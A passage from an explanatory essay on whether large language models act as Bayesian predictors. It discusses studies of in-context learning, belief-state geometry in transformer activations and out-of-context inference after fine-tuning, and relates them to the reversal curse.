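*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) used this property to test Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in three experiments with artificial data from simple, known processes. The property held when the models continued the data for a short stretch, but over longer stretches their predictions drifted from where they had started. Falck and colleagues call this "introspective hallucination" because the model in effect invents new evidence by querying itself.

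Falck and colleagues also checked whether the models' uncertainty fell as it should when they had more data. The Bayesian predictor's uncertainty about the coin's bias has a standard deviation of 0.18 after three heads in four tosses, and 0.07 after thirty heads in forty. The models departed from this kind of pattern, and the researchers conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

To show why this matters, they imagine a company that is halfway through a drug trial with 100 patients and asks a language model to fill in the 50 missing results and predict whether the trial will succeed. The order of the patients doesn't affect whether the drug works, but a model that fails the test could give different predictions depending on which patient it fills in first.

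This result shows only that the drifting model's predictions are inconsistent with all the tosses coming from one coin. Its probabilities over strings are still coherent, because 0.73 is its probability for heads on the sixth toss, which differs from its probability for the fifth. A source that favours heads more and more over time could behave like that.

A Bayesian predictor of web text might also be uncertain about that claim. Sequences of zeros and ones in real documents often have patterns, so the predictions of a model that allows for them should depend on order. Xie and colleagues also found that the models in their artificial setting were sensitive to the order of the examples. This defence is weaker when a prompt makes clear that a single coin produced all the tosses.

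The two studies are therefore compatible if the Bayesian account is treated as approximate. A model can narrow down the possible concepts much as a Bayesian would and still drift when it continues a long sequence. How closely a model follows Bayesian inference may also vary by task. *AutoElicit* (2024) allows for this by testing whether a model's predictions on a particular task are consistent with Bayesian inference.

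### Activations that track beliefs

Tests of outputs can show at most that a model behaves like a Bayesian predictor. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024), by Shai and colleagues, looks for a Bayesian predictor's beliefs in the model's internal activations.

Their models learned to predict the output of a simple artificial process with hidden states. An observer who knows the rules of such a process but can't see its state can keep track of the probabilities by Bayes' rule. Suppose, for illustration, that a machine has two states. State A prints a 1 with probability 0.8, state B prints a 1 with probability 0.2, and after each symbol the machine switches state with probability 0.1. An observer who starts out undecided and sees a 1 now gives A a probability of 0.8. After allowing for a possible switch, the figure is

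$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74.$$

Each new symbol moves the observer's belief again.

One process in the study has three hidden states, so a belief consists of three probabilities that sum to 1 and can be drawn as a point in a triangle. Each symbol moves the point according to a fixed rule. Over many sequences, the points form a fractal, which the researchers could calculate without looking at any network.

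They then recorded the activations of a trained transformer while it read many sequences. A linear projection of these activations onto a plane closely matched the predicted fractal. The transformer had received only the symbols, with no information about the hidden states or Bayes' rule.

This is the clearest support for the idea behind Sutskever's argument, that a good enough predictor will represent whatever produces its data. The match is also very specific, because the fractal has detail at every scale. But finding the pattern in the activations doesn't by itself show that the network uses it.

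The conditions were also unusually favourable. The process was tiny compared with natural language, and a network can get close to the lowest possible loss on it. The beliefs concern the current state of one sequence, which the network infers from the symbols in its context. They correspond to in-context knowledge, which the reversal curse doesn't affect. The experiment doesn't show that gradient descent updates stored facts about the world in a Bayesian way.

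### Inference across training documents

Such a test needs evidence that enters the weights through training. *Connecting the Dots* (2024), by Treutlein and colleagues, describes experiments that meet this requirement, including one much like the coin example from the forum discussion. After fine-tuning on individual flips, a model could report whether the coin was biased, although no training document mentioned a bias.

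Another experiment fine-tuned a model on documents that referred to a city by a code name and gave only its distances from known cities. The model could then say that the city was Paris and answer further questions about it, without the documents in its prompt and without writing out its reasoning. Such inferences were unreliable, however, especially for smaller models and complicated hidden facts.

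This seems hard to reconcile with the reversal curse, because combining distances from separate documents to identify a city is more sophisticated than reversing one sentence. The difference probably comes from what training rewards.

Each distance places the mystery city on a circle around a known city, and three such circles usually meet at only one point. A model could memorise every distance separately, but it already has a lot of information about Paris, including roughly how far it is from other places. If training makes the code name's internal representation similar to that of Paris, the loss falls on all the documents at once. Gradients from the separate documents therefore push the weights in a common direction, without anyone stating the answer.

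The test questions then start from the code name. When asked which country the mystery city is in, the model treats the code name much like "Paris" and answers using links already built in pre-training. In reversal-curse terms, these are forward questions, because the code name is what the model learned about.

Daphne Barrington's connection with "A Journey Through Time" is arbitrary, so no existing knowledge would make a sentence about her easier to predict. Training on that sentence then leaves the reverse prediction unchanged, as in the four-token table.

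The same explanation covers a result that looks like reversal. *Connecting the Dots* reports that models trained only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function could describe the function and compute its inverse. If a function turns 3 into 8 and 10 into 15, a model that links it to "add 5" can invert it using subtraction, which it has already learned, without recalling any training pair backward. An arbitrary codebook follows no familiar rule, and the models that Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues trained on codebooks could not use entries from memory in a new way.

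These experiments are therefore good evidence for coherence over claims in one respect, because training on scattered text changed the model's answers to questions worded quite differently, as it would change a Bayesian predictor's. The fine-tuning experiments on reversal never showed this much. But if the explanation above is right, the inference should still work in only one direction. A model that has inferred that the mystery city is Paris should be much worse at producing the code name when asked what else the documents called Paris.
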